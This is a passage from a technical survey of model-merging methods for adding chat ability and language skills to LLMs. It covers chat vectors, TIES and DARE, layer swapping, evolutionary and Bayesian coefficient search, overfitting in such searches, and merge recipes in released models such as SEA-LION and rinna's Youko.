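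That last difference comes entirely from the coding test MBPP, where task arithmetic scored 1.6 and the version with dropping scored 65.0. Their averages on the other eight scores are within 0.02 points of each other. The unmerged Gemma chat model scored only 15.4 on GSM8K in this set-up, which is implausibly low, so some of these very low scores may reflect the format of the answers.

### How much new-language text a merge can absorb

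If the language delta's size is the problem, merging should work best when there is little text to train on. In *Unlocking the Potential of Model Merging for Low-Resource Languages*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama 2 7B and seven languages it handled poorly. They continued the model's pretraining on each language, mixing in English text to limit forgetting. They also fine-tuned the original base model on about 160,000 English task examples. The resulting delta resembles a chat vector but includes no preference training.

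They then compared two ways of getting a model that can solve tasks in the new language. One merges the continued-pretrained model with the English fine-tuned model. The other fine-tunes the continued-pretrained model directly on the same English examples. The scores below average tests of text classification, reading comprehension and, in most languages, mathematics. (Tests differ between languages, so only the scores within a row are comparable.)

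| Language | Tokens of new text | Fine-tuning | Weighted average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 0.4 billion | 49.46 | 42.64 | 52.43 |
| Odia | 0.8 billion | 44.56 | 53.59 | 56.49 |
| Mongolian | 0.9 billion | 24.29 | 31.09 | 32.56 |
| Tibetan | 1.0 billion | 42.36 | 44.30 | 47.86 |
| Telugu | 8 billion | 37.96 | 37.58 | 39.50 |
| Tamil | 8 billion | 53.95 | 57.56 | 58.46 |
| Bengali | 16 billion | 42.19 | 37.19 | 40.31 |

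TIES beat fine-tuning in every language except Bengali, which had the most text. The same pattern appeared during Bengali training, where the TIES merge was better at every checkpoint below 10.4 billion tokens and fine-tuning was better beyond 14.4 billion. In Telugu, the TIES merge was better at every checkpoint, though its lead had narrowed slightly by the time training stopped at 8 billion tokens.

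The TIES merge also wrote fewer answers containing bytes that don't form valid characters, with 42 on 200 Mongolian mathematics problems compared with 74 for the fine-tuned model. A three-way merge of the Mongolian, Uyghur and English models scored 30.61 in Mongolian and 52.40 in Uyghur, close to the scores of the two separate merges.

TIES does much better here than with Sailor, probably because of its densities. Tao and colleagues tuned a density for each delta on validation data, and in most cases the best setting kept 20% of the English fine-tuning delta and all of the language delta. This fits the finding that Sailor tolerates little trimming.

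They attribute the slowdown with more text to sign election. As training continues, the language delta grows, and its sign is elected in more conflicts. In Bengali, the share of surviving fine-tuning entries that the election discards rose by about 4 percentage points. Their variant, TIES-SV, restores some of these entries, choosing those closest in magnitude to the language entries they conflict with.

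Rescuing 4% of the entries raised the Bengali average from 40.31 to 40.83. In both classification and mathematics, the gain was one more correct answer out of about 200. This is too small to confirm the explanation, and the average is still below fine-tuning's 42.19. Another possible cause of the gap is that fine-tuning can adjust to the new weights, while a delta from the original base model fits them less well the further they move from that base.

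Plain addition also works when continued pretraining uses little text. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 base models on 784 million tokens of Cantonese, written Chinese and English, then added the official chat vectors at full strength. The 8B model averaged 69.51 on a Hong Kong benchmark, about 2 points above the official chat model. The 30B-A3B model, which uses only part of its weights for each token, scored 74.36, which was 1.94 points below the official one. The gap was largest on English questions, where about 4% of its answers had trouble ending.

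The merged 8B model had another problem that multiple-choice scores did not show. On a sample mathematics question in Cantonese, it reasoned in Simplified Chinese, as the official chat model did. Cantonese writers in Hong Kong use traditional characters, and the simplified script writes two different Cantonese words in that question the same way. The chat vector transferred the chat model's language habits along with its instruction following, as Llama 2's chat vector did with English. Cheng and colleagues got the model to reason in Cantonese only through later reinforcement learning.

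Developers with a lot of text tend to train more instead of merging. According to *OPENSEAL* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026), Sailor 2 went through continued pretraining on 500 billion tokens and then two stages each of instruction tuning and preference tuning, although SEA-LION, another model family for Southeast Asia, also used merging between its training stages.

### Different coefficients for different deltas and layers

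One simple remedy for unequal deltas is to scale only one of them. *Enemray* (2026) does this for Hassaniya, a variety of Arabic spoken in Mauritania. It trains a small language adapter on the base model, processing about 42 million tokens, then multiplies the adapter by 0.7 and merges it into the instruction-tuned model. This is the same sum as before, with a coefficient of 1 on the chat vector and 0.7 on the language delta. *Soro* (2026) averages an instruction-tuned Tajik model with Gemma 3's official chat model and measures accuracy in Tajik at different weights.

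A single merge ratio for the whole network may still not be enough. *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (2025) merges Typhoon, a Thai model, with DeepSeek R1 70B Distill, which reasons well but has difficulty writing Thai. A merge with 75% DeepSeek in every layer scored better than one with 75% Typhoon and came within 3% of DeepSeek on reasoning, but its accuracy in using the right language still suffered. If language and reasoning depend on different layers, varying the ratio by layer could preserve more of both abilities.

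There is some evidence that training on a language and training on a task change largely different weights. Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B on English mathematics and on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese. Language training mostly changed the attention weights in the first and last few layers. Mathematics training mainly changed the second half of the network, and resetting the mathematics model's first five and last two layers to their original values didn't hurt its performance.

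They therefore took the mathematics model and replaced its first three to five layers, and up to two of its last layers, with those of the language model. They could also average a few layers in between, though this made no measurable difference. In Swahili, the swapped models solved 32.4% of school mathematics problems on average, compared with 29.5% for the mathematics models alone, 29.3% for plain averaging and 29.5% for TIES. A single model trained on both datasets scored 32.1%. In Japanese, the swapped models scored 38.5%, well below the mathematics models' 42.7%.

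Swapping avoids the size mismatch because each swapped layer comes from a single model, so large and small deltas are not combined in those layers. But the layers still have to work together, which gets harder as the models move apart. The experiments used only 30,000 to 40,000 training examples per model. To map where a language model had changed, Bandarkar and colleagues counted rows with an average change above 0.000019, whereas changes of several thousandths are common in Sailor. They conjecture that models with more training would need the averaged layers in between, and say it is unclear when swapping would stop working. A chat vector's effects may also be in different layers from those of mathematics training.

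In a follow-up, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, Bandarkar and Peng (2025) found smaller gains when they repeated the comparison with four instruction-tuned models in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. The average score was 19.0% before training, 20.4% after training on mixed data, and 21.5% with layer swapping. They tried three ways of dividing the weights and generally reported the best result. Because these models could already chat before training, the experiment doesn't show whether swapping can add chat ability to a continued-pretrained model.

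Other methods compute a coefficient for each layer. *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* (2026) estimates each layer's sensitivity by running eight inputs of random tokens through the base model, then multiplies it by the squared length of the layer's delta. Layers with a high product get small coefficients. This product is close to the quadratic term τᵀHτ for that layer, so the method would shrink an oversized language delta where it is most likely to do harm. However, it was designed for merging reasoning models, not for adding languages.

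*Expert Merging* (2025) learns the coefficients instead. It runs unlabelled inputs from each expert's field through the merged model and adjusts the coefficients until the model's activations and output scores resemble that expert's. For a chat and language merge, this would require choosing which model to imitate on questions in the new language, since neither answers them well.

### What each remedy needs

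| Remedy | Data for the merge | Tuning or training |
|---|---|---|
| Chat vector at full strength | none | none |
| Separate coefficient for each delta | test questions for both abilities | one trial merge per setting |
| TIES or TIES-SV with separate densities | validation questions | up to 36 pairs of densities |
| WIDEN | none to compute coefficients, test questions to choose t | two trial merges |
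| Layer swapping | none with default layers, test questions otherwise | none, or one trial merge per layout |
| Layer coefficients from random inputs | none | none for individual layers |
| Expert Merging | unlabelled inputs from each field | a short training run for the coefficients |
| Fine-tuning after continued pretraining | instruction data, possibly in English | a full fine-tuning run |

Tuning is hardest for the languages that need merging most, because few test questions exist in them. For Tibetan, Uyghur and Mongolian, Tao and colleagues had to choose among the 36 pairs of densities using only 128 validation questions per language, 20 of them in mathematics.

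## Searching for merging coefficients by evolution

Every method so far depends on coefficients and densities that someone has to choose. Huang and colleagues tried two coefficients for their chat vector, and Tao and colleagues tried 36 pairs of densities. Merging three models with a weight and a density for each involves six settings, and testing every combination of five values per setting would take 5⁶ = 15,625 merges. Evolutionary merging instead uses a program that chooses the next merges to try based on the scores of earlier ones.

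### The search loop and CMA-ES

Ordinary gradient training isn't well suited to finding merging coefficients, because a merge's score is usually the number of test problems it answers correctly. A tiny change in a coefficient usually leaves that number the same and sometimes makes it jump.

The usual search algorithm is CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It draws its proposals from a normal distribution with a centre m, a step size σ and a matrix C that sets the distribution's shape. Each round has five steps:

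1. Draw a batch of candidates x = m + σy, where y is a random vector with covariance C.
2. Build and score a merged model for each candidate, then rank the candidates.
3. Move m to a weighted average of the better candidates, with the most weight on the best.
4. Stretch C along the directions in which the good candidates differed from the old centre. If they tend to combine a higher chat weight with a lower language weight, later batches will vary the two together.
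5. Increase σ if the centre keeps moving in the same direction, and reduce it if successive moves cancel out.

The algorithm uses only the ranking of the merges, so any score that can order them will work. Genetic algorithms follow the same loop but make new candidates by combining the settings of two good ones and adding small random changes.

The same loop can also rearrange layers. The weights stay fixed, and the program chooses a path through the layers of two models, for example ten layers of one followed by a layer of the other. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* tested both kinds of search. For two 32-layer models, the layer search had 192 on-off switches, plus numbers that rescale the activations passed between layers. The layer search gave weaker results than mixing weights and made the model larger, so the rest of this section is about mixing.

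### Sakana AI's Japanese mathematics model

Sakana AI released its experiment in 2024 and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The three source models descend from Mistral-7B-v0.1. Shisa Gamma is the Japanese chat model, and WizardMath and Abel are the English mathematics models.

The researchers merged the three source models with DARE-TIES, giving each one a weight and a density. CMA-ES started all six settings at 0.5 with a step size of 1/6. Its default batch size for six settings is nine, so the 1,000 trials amount to about 111 rounds. The score was accuracy on 1,069 problems from the GSM8K test set, translated into Japanese. An answer counted as correct only if its last number was right and its reasoning was in Japanese. The researchers avoided the GSM8K training set because the mathematics models had already been trained on it.

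The final test used the other 250 GSM8K test problems, in the Japanese version from the multilingual benchmark MGSM. The second column below shows the average score on nine Japanese tests, one of which also covers mathematics.

| Model | Japanese mathematics | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese) | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| TIES, untuned | 4.4 | 63.7 |
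| DARE-TIES, untuned | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| DARE-TIES, searched | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Best fine-tuned model | 43.2 | 55.9 |

The searched merge solved 130 of the 250 problems, compared with 88 for untuned DARE-TIES, a gap too large to be chance. The best fine-tuned model, a version of WizardMath trained on the same 1,069 problems, solved 108. The 22-problem difference is about two standard errors if the scores are treated as independent, so the merge's advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain. Fine-tuning also lowered WizardMath's general Japanese score by about four points, while the merge scored higher than all three of its source models.

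The merge's average score on general Japanese tests is 4.4 points higher than Shisa Gamma's, and about half of that gain comes from the mathematics test included in the average. Most of the rest comes from a reading test on which both mathematics models already beat Shisa Gamma. On JNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the merge scored 65.7, below Shisa Gamma's 72.1.

The mathematics models' low scores may be due more to their weak Japanese than to weak mathematics. WizardMath solves 83.2% of GSM8K problems in English. In a related experiment with 13B models, the English mathematics model sometimes reasoned correctly but in English, which counted as a failure. Some of the merge's gain therefore probably comes from getting a good mathematics model to write in Japanese.

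The untuned merges are a weak baseline because their settings came from a popular tutorial, while the searched merge was the best of 1,000 attempts. The experiment shows that tuning matters a lot, but it doesn't show that CMA-ES is needed, because it didn't include a comparison with 1,000 random settings. Comparing methods at their default settings is also an unreliable way to choose between them. Untuned DARE-TIES beat untuned TIES by 31 points here, but when Sakana AI merged Shisa Gamma with the language part of a vision model, TIES scored 16.0 on Japanese questions about images and DARE-TIES scored 9.4. The searched merge of those two models scored 19.7.

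The method also worked on two models built from Llama 2 13B. They scored 13.2 and 8.0 on Japanese mathematics, and the merge found by the search scored 31.2. Adding the layer search to the 7B merge raised its mathematics score from 52.0 to 55.2, a gain of eight problems, but the model grew to 10 billion parameters and its general Japanese score fell to 66.2.

### The settings it found

The three weights were similar and summed to nearly 2, so each delta had only about two-thirds of its full strength. Sakana AI's researchers nevertheless take the sum as a sign that amplifying the models' contributions works better than interpolating between them. The two mathematics deltas probably overlap, so together they may push the model further towards mathematics than either would alone.

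Another of their experiments casts doubt on how much the total matters. When they repeated the search with normalized weights, the merge solved only five fewer mathematics problems, scoring 50.0. Its general Japanese score was 65.9 instead of 70.5, but with one search of each kind, it is hard to know whether normalization caused the difference.

The Japanese model, Shisa Gamma, received by far the highest density. Its base model had trained on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text, so its delta should tolerate little pruning, like the other continued-pretraining deltas above. CMA-ES found this setting using only the scores, not the size of the deltas.

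The exact values are less reliable than the overall pattern. At 50% accuracy, a score on 1,069 problems has a standard error of 1.5 points, so many neighbouring settings would be indistinguishable. The researchers also tried separate settings for different groups of layers and saw no notable improvement, which they attribute to the limited data.

Adding settings to the search can hurt the result. Including models unrelated to Japanese or mathematics, such as a German and a biomedical one, lowered the score from 50.0 to 48.4 with four extra models and to 40.8 with eight. An ideal search would give the extra models zero weight, but 1,000 trials were apparently too few to find such a solution with up to 22 settings to tune.

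### The cost of a million answers

*Knowledge Fusion By Evolving Weights of Language Models* (2024) gives a formula for the running time of an evolutionary search:

T = G × N × (t₁ + L × t₂)

G is the number of rounds, N the number of candidates per round, L the number of test problems, t₁ the time to make a candidate and t₂ the time to answer one problem. Sakana AI's search used G × N = 1,000 and L = 1,069, so it required about 1.07 million answers.

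*MERGE³* (Mencattini, Minut et al., 2025) estimates that one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, could score eight merged models on 1,000 problems each in 12 hours. At that rate, an evolutionary search that scored 1,000 models would take 62 days. MERGE³ instead scores each candidate on a small random sample of the problems and estimates its accuracy on the rest.

The estimate uses item response theory, a statistical method for scoring exams. The chance that model m solves problem i is

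P = 1 / (1 + exp(βᵢ − αᵢ·γₘ))

where βᵢ is the problem's difficulty, αᵢ describes the abilities it requires and γₘ is a list of the model's abilities. Mencattini and colleagues fit the problems' values to published results from many models, then measure each source model's abilities once on the full set of problems. They assume that a merged model's abilities are a weighted sum of its sources' abilities, so the small sample only has to determine the weights. The estimated accuracy combines the observed answers on the sample with the predicted answers on the remaining problems.

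The assumption is questionable for merges meant to create a new ability. If the weights are positive and sum to 1, the predicted chance of solving any problem lies between those of the two source models. Yet a merge of a Japanese model and a mathematics model is useful because it solves problems that neither can solve. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that abilities may combine in less regular ways. Their estimates for six existing merged models were more accurate than those of general-purpose versions of the method.

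Mencattini and colleagues ran smaller searches for a Japanese mathematics model and compared the results with Sakana AI's. Both groups used Shisa Gamma and Abel, but Mencattini and colleagues replaced WizardMath with another mathematics model.

| Search | Problems per candidate | Candidates | Time on one RTX 4090 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI | 1,000 | 1,000 | 62 days | 49% |
| *MERGE³* | 100 | 175 | 21 hours | 42% |
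| *MERGE³* | 50 | 175 | 12 hours 20 minutes | 38% |
| *MERGE³* | 30 | 175 | 10 hours 30 minutes | 38% |
| *MERGE³* | 20 | 175 | 10 hours 15 minutes | 34% |

Mencattini and colleagues describe this as a fiftyfold reduction in computation that preserves performance, but even their largest search ended seven points lower. The trade-off may still be worthwhile, since few hobbyists can spare a graphics card for two months.

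Cutting the sample from 50 problems to 20 saves only two hours, because each candidate also takes a fixed time before it answers any problems. The timings imply that this is about two and a half minutes, and that each problem then adds about three seconds. *Knowledge Fusion By Evolving Weights of Language Models* treats the fixed time, t₁, as negligible, which is reasonable for 1,000 problems but not for 20.

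The same team released this method in an open-source library, *Mergenetic*. According to Minut, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), it offers six merging methods and 19 search algorithms, some of which can optimize several scores at once, while *mergekit*'s own evolutionary search offered only CMA-ES and scored every candidate on the full test set. In one example, the team merged Italian, English, German and Dutch models using 20 science questions per language. Accuracy rose in every language, including from 75% to 79% in English and from 50% to 69% in Dutch.

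### Using fewer trials

Bayesian optimization also saves compute by choosing each candidate more carefully. It fits a statistical model to all the scores so far and uses it to predict the score of any untested settings and how uncertain that prediction is. It then tries the merge with the greatest expected improvement.

*Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues, 2026) applies this to several abilities at once. Its program looks for the Pareto front, the set of merges that no other merge beats on every score. The user can see the possible trade-offs before deciding how much mathematical ability to give up for better instruction following. This suits chat vectors because a single coefficient often has to balance two behaviours.

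The experiments merged instruction-following, mathematics and code versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each search used 30% of the test problems, and the other 70% served as the final test. On average over ten runs, Bayesian optimization found a better set of merges than random search in 11 of 12 comparisons. It also tried slightly more merges, with 4 to 18 initial ones plus 100 guided ones, against 100 in total for random search. The gain was small when the search had only one coefficient to choose and larger in several of the searches with four to eight settings.

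The simplest chat vector merges have two coefficients, one for the chat vector and one for the language delta. A five-by-five grid over them needs only 25 merges, and a sophisticated search algorithm is unlikely to find much that the grid misses. Such algorithms become more useful when there are also densities or per-layer settings to tune.

In *EvoGM*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network to propose coefficients. It learns to turn poor coefficients into ones that resemble the best found so far, while a second network learns the reverse, which helps keep the proposals varied. After each round, the best merges replace the original experts. These new experts are weighted sums of the original deltas, so later rounds can reach larger coefficients but don't add any directions that the first round lacked.

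Some methods avoid trial merges. *Expert Merging* learns a coefficient for each layer by imitating the experts, using only 5 to 10 unlabelled inputs per task. On Mistral-7B, it combined the official chat model with a mathematics model and a code model. The merge averaged 47.4 over five tests, compared with 42.2 for task arithmetic and 43.5 for TIES. More than half of its lead over task arithmetic came from MBPP, the Python test, where task arithmetic scored unusually low. On AlpacaEval, the merge scored 77.8, compared with 71.4 for the chat model.

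With so few inputs, the coefficients have to stay close to a sensible starting point. *Expert Merging* starts from values already tuned for task arithmetic and penalizes any movement away from them. Without this penalty, the average fell to 40.8, below that of plain task arithmetic. The method therefore refines a reasonable merge that someone must find first.

### A search that lost to plain averaging

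*Black-Box Optimization of Mixed Binary-Continuous Variables* (Niloy, 2026) reports some of the worst results for TIES and DELLA. The experiment merges Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model, with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a chat model. Each of the 291 weight tensors has an on-off switch and a mixing coefficient. A tensor keeps its base values unless its switch is on, in which case it becomes a mixture of the two models. Niloy calls this merging in data flow space, Sakana AI's term for rearranging layers, but the formula only mixes weights.

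A coefficient has no effect when its switch is off, so the number of coefficients that matter depends on the switches. Niloy argues that this dependence makes the search difficult and that methods designed for it should do better. In the experiment, however, the program set the switches at random and used CMA-ES only for the coefficients of tensors whose switches were on, about 147 on average. It ran 15 rounds of eight candidates. Those 120 trials are far too few to learn how 147 coefficients interact, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a search with many more trials could do.

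The table gives accuracy on the full tests and on the small sets of questions used during development. MMLU tests general knowledge with four choices per question.

| Model | GSM8K, full | GSM8K, 97 questions | MMLU, full | MMLU, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 36.77 | 85.4 | 51.10 | 86.0 |
| Averaging | 34.57 | 84.4 | 50.40 | 93.0 |
| Searched merge | 28.56 | 88.1 | 43.08 | 93.2 |
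| DARE | 23.88 | 77.3 | 34.42 | 92.2 |
| TIES | 13.72 | 53.1 | 30.48 | 90.0 |
| Base model | 6.67 | 43.8 | 20.37 | 89.0 |
| DELLA | 4.12 | 53.1 | 26.93 | 69.2 |

The baselines have serious problems. The base model scored 20.37% on the full MMLU, where guessing would give 25%. With 14,042 questions, that score is too low to be bad luck, so the scoring program probably failed to read many of the model's answers. The same model scored 89.0% on the 100-question set. Even the chat model's GSM8K accuracy was more than twice as high on the small set as on the full one. The full scores may therefore depend as much on how well each merge keeps the expected answer format as on its knowledge.

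Niloy attributes the failure of TIES and DELLA to the large difference between a base model and a chat model, so that trimming or dropping parts of it destroys essential changes. That could be partly right, since random dropping is known to fail on large deltas. Mistral fine-tuned Instruct-v0.2 from its v0.2 base model, not from v0.1, so the difference between Instruct-v0.2 and v0.1 includes changes to the base model as well as chat training.

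But this test involves hardly any merging. If v0.1 is the reference model for TIES, the chat model's delta is the only one, and TIES just trims it. Niloy doesn't report the densities or the reference model, so we can't tell how much of the delta was trimmed. The failure also can't support the argument about switches and coefficients, because TIES and DELLA involve no search.

No merge beat the chat model, which is also unsurprising because the base model had no extra skill to contribute. In the development tests, accuracy on the 97 questions rose from 51.7% to 86.8% as the share of tensors switched on rose from 10% to 90%. The simplest explanation is that merges did better the more of the chat model they kept. These results are a reason for caution about pruning a chat vector with default settings, but they don't show how TIES or DELLA handles a chat vector combined with a language or skill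 delta.

### Overfitting to the scored problems

A search picks the merge with the highest score, and that score is partly luck. Suppose K candidates all have true accuracy p, and the program scores each on n problems with independent errors. The standard error of each score is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the best score will exceed p by about 3.2 standard errors when K is 1,000, or 2.7 when K is 175. At 50% accuracy, the excess is about 5 points for Sakana AI's search. For the searches by Mencattini and colleagues, it would be about 13 points with 100 problems and 30 points with 20, if they ranked candidates by raw accuracy. Real candidates make many of the same mistakes, so the true effect is smaller, but the chosen merge still needs a separate test.

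Jiang and colleagues report both kinds of score for merges of ten experts built on Qwen2.5-1.5B. They ran a separate search for each test. The first number in each cell is accuracy on the questions used for the search, and the second is accuracy on new questions.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.5 → 15.5 | 27.1 → 20.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 35.0 → 26.0 | 28.6 → 23.4 |
| CMA-ES | 43.0 → 34.3 | 38.6 → 21.7 |
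| *EvoGM* | 49.5 → 43.4 | 42.9 → 22.4 |

On GSM8K, the search questions were evidently easier than the new ones. The unmerged base model scored 10 points lower on the new questions and CMA-ES nearly 9 points lower, so the searched merge kept its whole advantage and its drop is not evidence of overfitting. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, CMA-ES led the base model by 11.5 points on the search questions but by only 1.0 on new ones, and *EvoGM*'s lead shrank from 15.8 points to 1.7. Both ended below task arithmetic. The MMLU-Pro search scores are all multiples of 1/70, so that search probably used just 70 questions.

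Niloy's searched merge also reversed, beating the chat model by 2.7 points on the 97 GSM8K questions but losing to it by 8.2 points on the full test. Because the baselines are inconsistent, it is hard to say how much of this reversal is due to overfitting.

Mencattini and colleagues tested whether their gains came only from adapting to the prompt format. They ran the same search on an Italian model merged with itself, and accuracy on Italian mathematics problems fell. They conclude that the gains in their other merges came from transfer between models. This control is weak because any mixture of a model with itself is the same model, and pruning or rescaling its delta gives the search little room to adapt. Sakana AI's separate set of 250 problems is better evidence, although they come from the same source as the problems used in the search.

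Public leaderboards can lead to the same overfitting across many developers. The Sakana AI paper describes Automerger, an experiment that repeatedly merged two random models from the top 20 of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Merges that scored well could join the leaderboard and be used in later merges. Sakana AI's researchers predicted that this would produce models that overfit the leaderboard's tests, even though no single program was searching for the best score.

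### Behaviour that the score leaves out

Even a search that tests merges on many problems protects only the behaviour it scores. Sakana AI required answers in Japanese, so merges that drifted into English lost points. Huang and colleagues' full-strength chat vector would have scored badly under this rule, but a search that used only GPT-4's grades could have kept it.

The score in the Japanese experiment did not protect refusals. It depended only on the final number and the language of the answer, so a merge that solved one more problem ranked higher even if it had stopped refusing harmful requests. The researchers did not include instruction tuning or alignment in their study, and they report that their merged models sometimes gave incoherent answers.

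Scoring candidates only on mathematics could harm the other behaviour that a chat vector adds. If a lower chat weight slightly improves mathematics, CMA-ES will lower it, regardless of the effect on the rest of the chat model's behaviour. If the weight makes no difference to mathematics, chance differences between scores will determine it. Searches with several objectives can include instruction following, the language of the answers or safety, but each extra objective needs its own test prompts and adds to the computation needed to evaluate every candidate.

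## Merge recipes in released models and how they compare with plain addition

Most of the released recipes below use round settings such as 0.5 or 1 instead of values found by search. They also combine merging with ordinary training, which makes it hard to tell how much the merging contributed. Controlled comparisons isolate the effect of merging, but few of them involve a chat vector.

### SEA-LION's three merges

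SEA-LION is AI Singapore's family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-LION*, describe how they built Llama-SEA-LION-v3-8B-IT. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which could already chat, and continued its pretraining on 200 billion tokens (55% Southeast Asian languages, 25% English and 20% code). This eroded the model's instruction following. They then fine-tuned it on about 9.5 million mostly English examples, and again on about 7.3 million examples, most of them in Southeast Asian languages. Four more steps followed:

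1. A DARE-TIES merge combined the two fine-tuned models, with the continued-pretrained model as the base.
2. A Consensus TA merge added three other chat models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself, an older SEA-LION model and Arcee's SuperNova-Lite.
3. Preference training with SimPO, a method similar to DPO, made the answers longer and more helpful.
4. A DELLA-Linear merge combined the models from before and after preference training, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base.

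SEA-HELM, the main benchmark, covers Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai and Tamil. The table gives its published average, then the unweighted mean across languages for each of its three kinds of test. The last column averages six English tests.

| Llama version | SEA-HELM average | Language tasks | Instruction following | Conversation | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.48 | 40.9 | 71.8 | 56.1 | 27.88 |
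| First fine-tuning | 50.76 | 44.4 | 67.3 | 45.2 | 24.51 |
| Second fine-tuning | 59.49 | 51.2 | 73.4 | 50.5 | 27.75 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 59.36 | 53.0 | 77.3 | 53.8 | 27.49 |
| Consensus TA merge | 58.01 | 49.8 | 82.2 | 58.2 | 29.96 |
| Preference training | 51.30 | 44.9 | 77.0 | 65.9 | 30.58 |
| DELLA-Linear merge | 61.84 | 55.4 | 82.2 | 65.4 | 30.39 |

The published average is unreliable for judging small changes. It fell slightly in the first merge, although nine of the ten scores listed for each model rose and the tenth stayed the same. The rise from 51.30 to 61.84 in the last merge mostly reversed an earlier drop. The model had scored 59.49 before any merging, so the three merges and the preference training together added 2.35 points.

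Ng and colleagues report a weight and a density of 1 for every merge. At a density of 1, DARE drops nothing, so the first merge used sign election without pruning. DELLA-Linear also drops nothing at that density, and it doesn't elect signs, so the last merge was plain addition.

For that last merge, let M be the model before preference training, M + s the model after it, and B the Llama chat model. If mergekit's normalize switch is on, B cancels out and the merge is the average of the two models, M + ½s. The released model would then be the Consensus TA merge plus half the change from preference training. If the switch is off, the result is M + (M − B) + s, which applies the whole change from B to M twice. The paper doesn't give this setting, but the average is more plausible, since doubling a delta from 200 billion tokens of training would probably break the model.

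Most of the scores are consistent with the merge acting like preference training at half strength. At full strength, preference training had raised the conversation score by 7.7 points and lowered the score on language tasks by 4.9. The merge kept nearly all of the gain and removed the loss, much as the quadratic approximation predicts when a coefficient is halved. The approximation doesn't explain why the score on language tasks ended 5.6 points above its level before preference training.

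The second merge used Consensus TA, which starts from the plain sum of the deltas and keeps only the weights that are important for at least two of the models. A weight is important for a model if that model's own delta there is large compared with the rest of the sum. The merge improved instruction following and conversation but lowered the Tamil score on language tasks from 46.6 to 35.4. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores only 15.4 on those tasks, so adding it back probably undid part of the Tamil training.

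### The Gemma version

The Gemma model is a cleaner test of a chat vector. Its first merge combined Google's chat model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, with the team's fine-tuned model, using Gemma-2-9B as the base. The method was again DELLA-Linear at a density of 1. The result is a weighted sum of a chat vector and a second delta from both language training and fine-tuning.

| Gemma version | SEA-HELM average | Language tasks | Instruction following | Conversation | English |
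|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 55.33 | 58.4 | 79.2 | 70.2 | 28.86 |
| Second fine-tuning | 66.66 | 60.2 | 82.8 | 59.4 | 33.48 |
| First merge | 69.26 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 65.3 | 35.15 |
| Preference training | 69.37 | 62.0 | 84.4 | 72.0 | 35.31 |
| Final merge | 69.35 | 62.3 | 87.0 | 69.4 | 35.43 |

The first merge beat both of its sources on language tasks, instruction following and English, and scored between them on conversation. The Sailor experiments would suggest a worse result after so much continued pretraining. The low peak learning rate of 0.00001 may have helped by keeping the language delta small, though the paper doesn't report the delta's size.

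Preference training hardly changed the Gemma model's average score, so there was little lost performance for the final merge to recover. The merge combined four models, including the continued-pretrained one and an outside chat model called FuseChat. It improved instruction following but made conversation somewhat worse. For both families, the team chose which models to merge based on trials, licences and performance. They don't compare their merge methods with a plain average of the weights, so we can't tell from the results whether sign election or Consensus TA helped.

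SEA-LION's developers may since have moved away from merging. *SEA-LION-v4.8 Collection* (2026), a report on the September 2026 release, describes the post-training as supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation, and its outline of the pipeline includes no merge. In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher model scores each token. The new models build on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. On an updated SEA-HELM, the 30-billion-parameter version scored 51.57 against Nemotron's 46.06, and the 120-billion-parameter version scored 63.44 against 49.30.

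### Chat vector recipes on model cards

The clearest published chat vector recipes come from Japan. In July 2024 the company rinna released two chat models built on Llama 3, each with a model card, the page that describes a model on Hugging Face. The card for rinna's *Llama 3 Youko 8B Instruct* gives the recipe as

θ_new = θ_SFT + 0.5·(θ_Llama-3-8B-Instruct − θ_Llama-3-8B)

where θ_SFT is a model that rinna had trained further on Japanese text and then fine-tuned on instructions. The sum leaves out the embedding layer, although the model uses Llama 3's original tokenizer and so has no mismatch to avoid. DPO on Japanese preference data followed.

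rinna's *Llama 3 Youko 70B Instruct* uses the same formula with the 70B models and lists no DPO. Neither card explains the choice of 0.5. Both warn that the finished model repeats itself more often than the model it was built from, and both recommend a penalty on repeated tokens. The cards don't name a cause, but DPO can't be the only one, since the 70B model went without it.

The community developer aixsatoshi made a simpler version of the 8B model, described in *Llama 3 youko 8b instruct chatvector*. The recipe adds 0.8 times the same chat vector to rinna's continued-pretrained model, with no fine-tuning. The higher coefficient makes sense because, in the original chat vector experiments, half the vector was enough only when a separate fine-tuning delta also added instruction-following ability.

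In 2025 rinna applied the same recipe to larger Qwen models. *Qwen2.5 Bakeneko 32B Instruct* combines a chat vector with the preference method SimPO. *QwQ Bakeneko 32B*, a reasoning model that follows the chat format of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, combines a chat vector with ORPO, another preference method. Apart from the community version, these models all pair the chat vector with the company's own training, and none of the model cards mentions trimming, random dropping or sign election.

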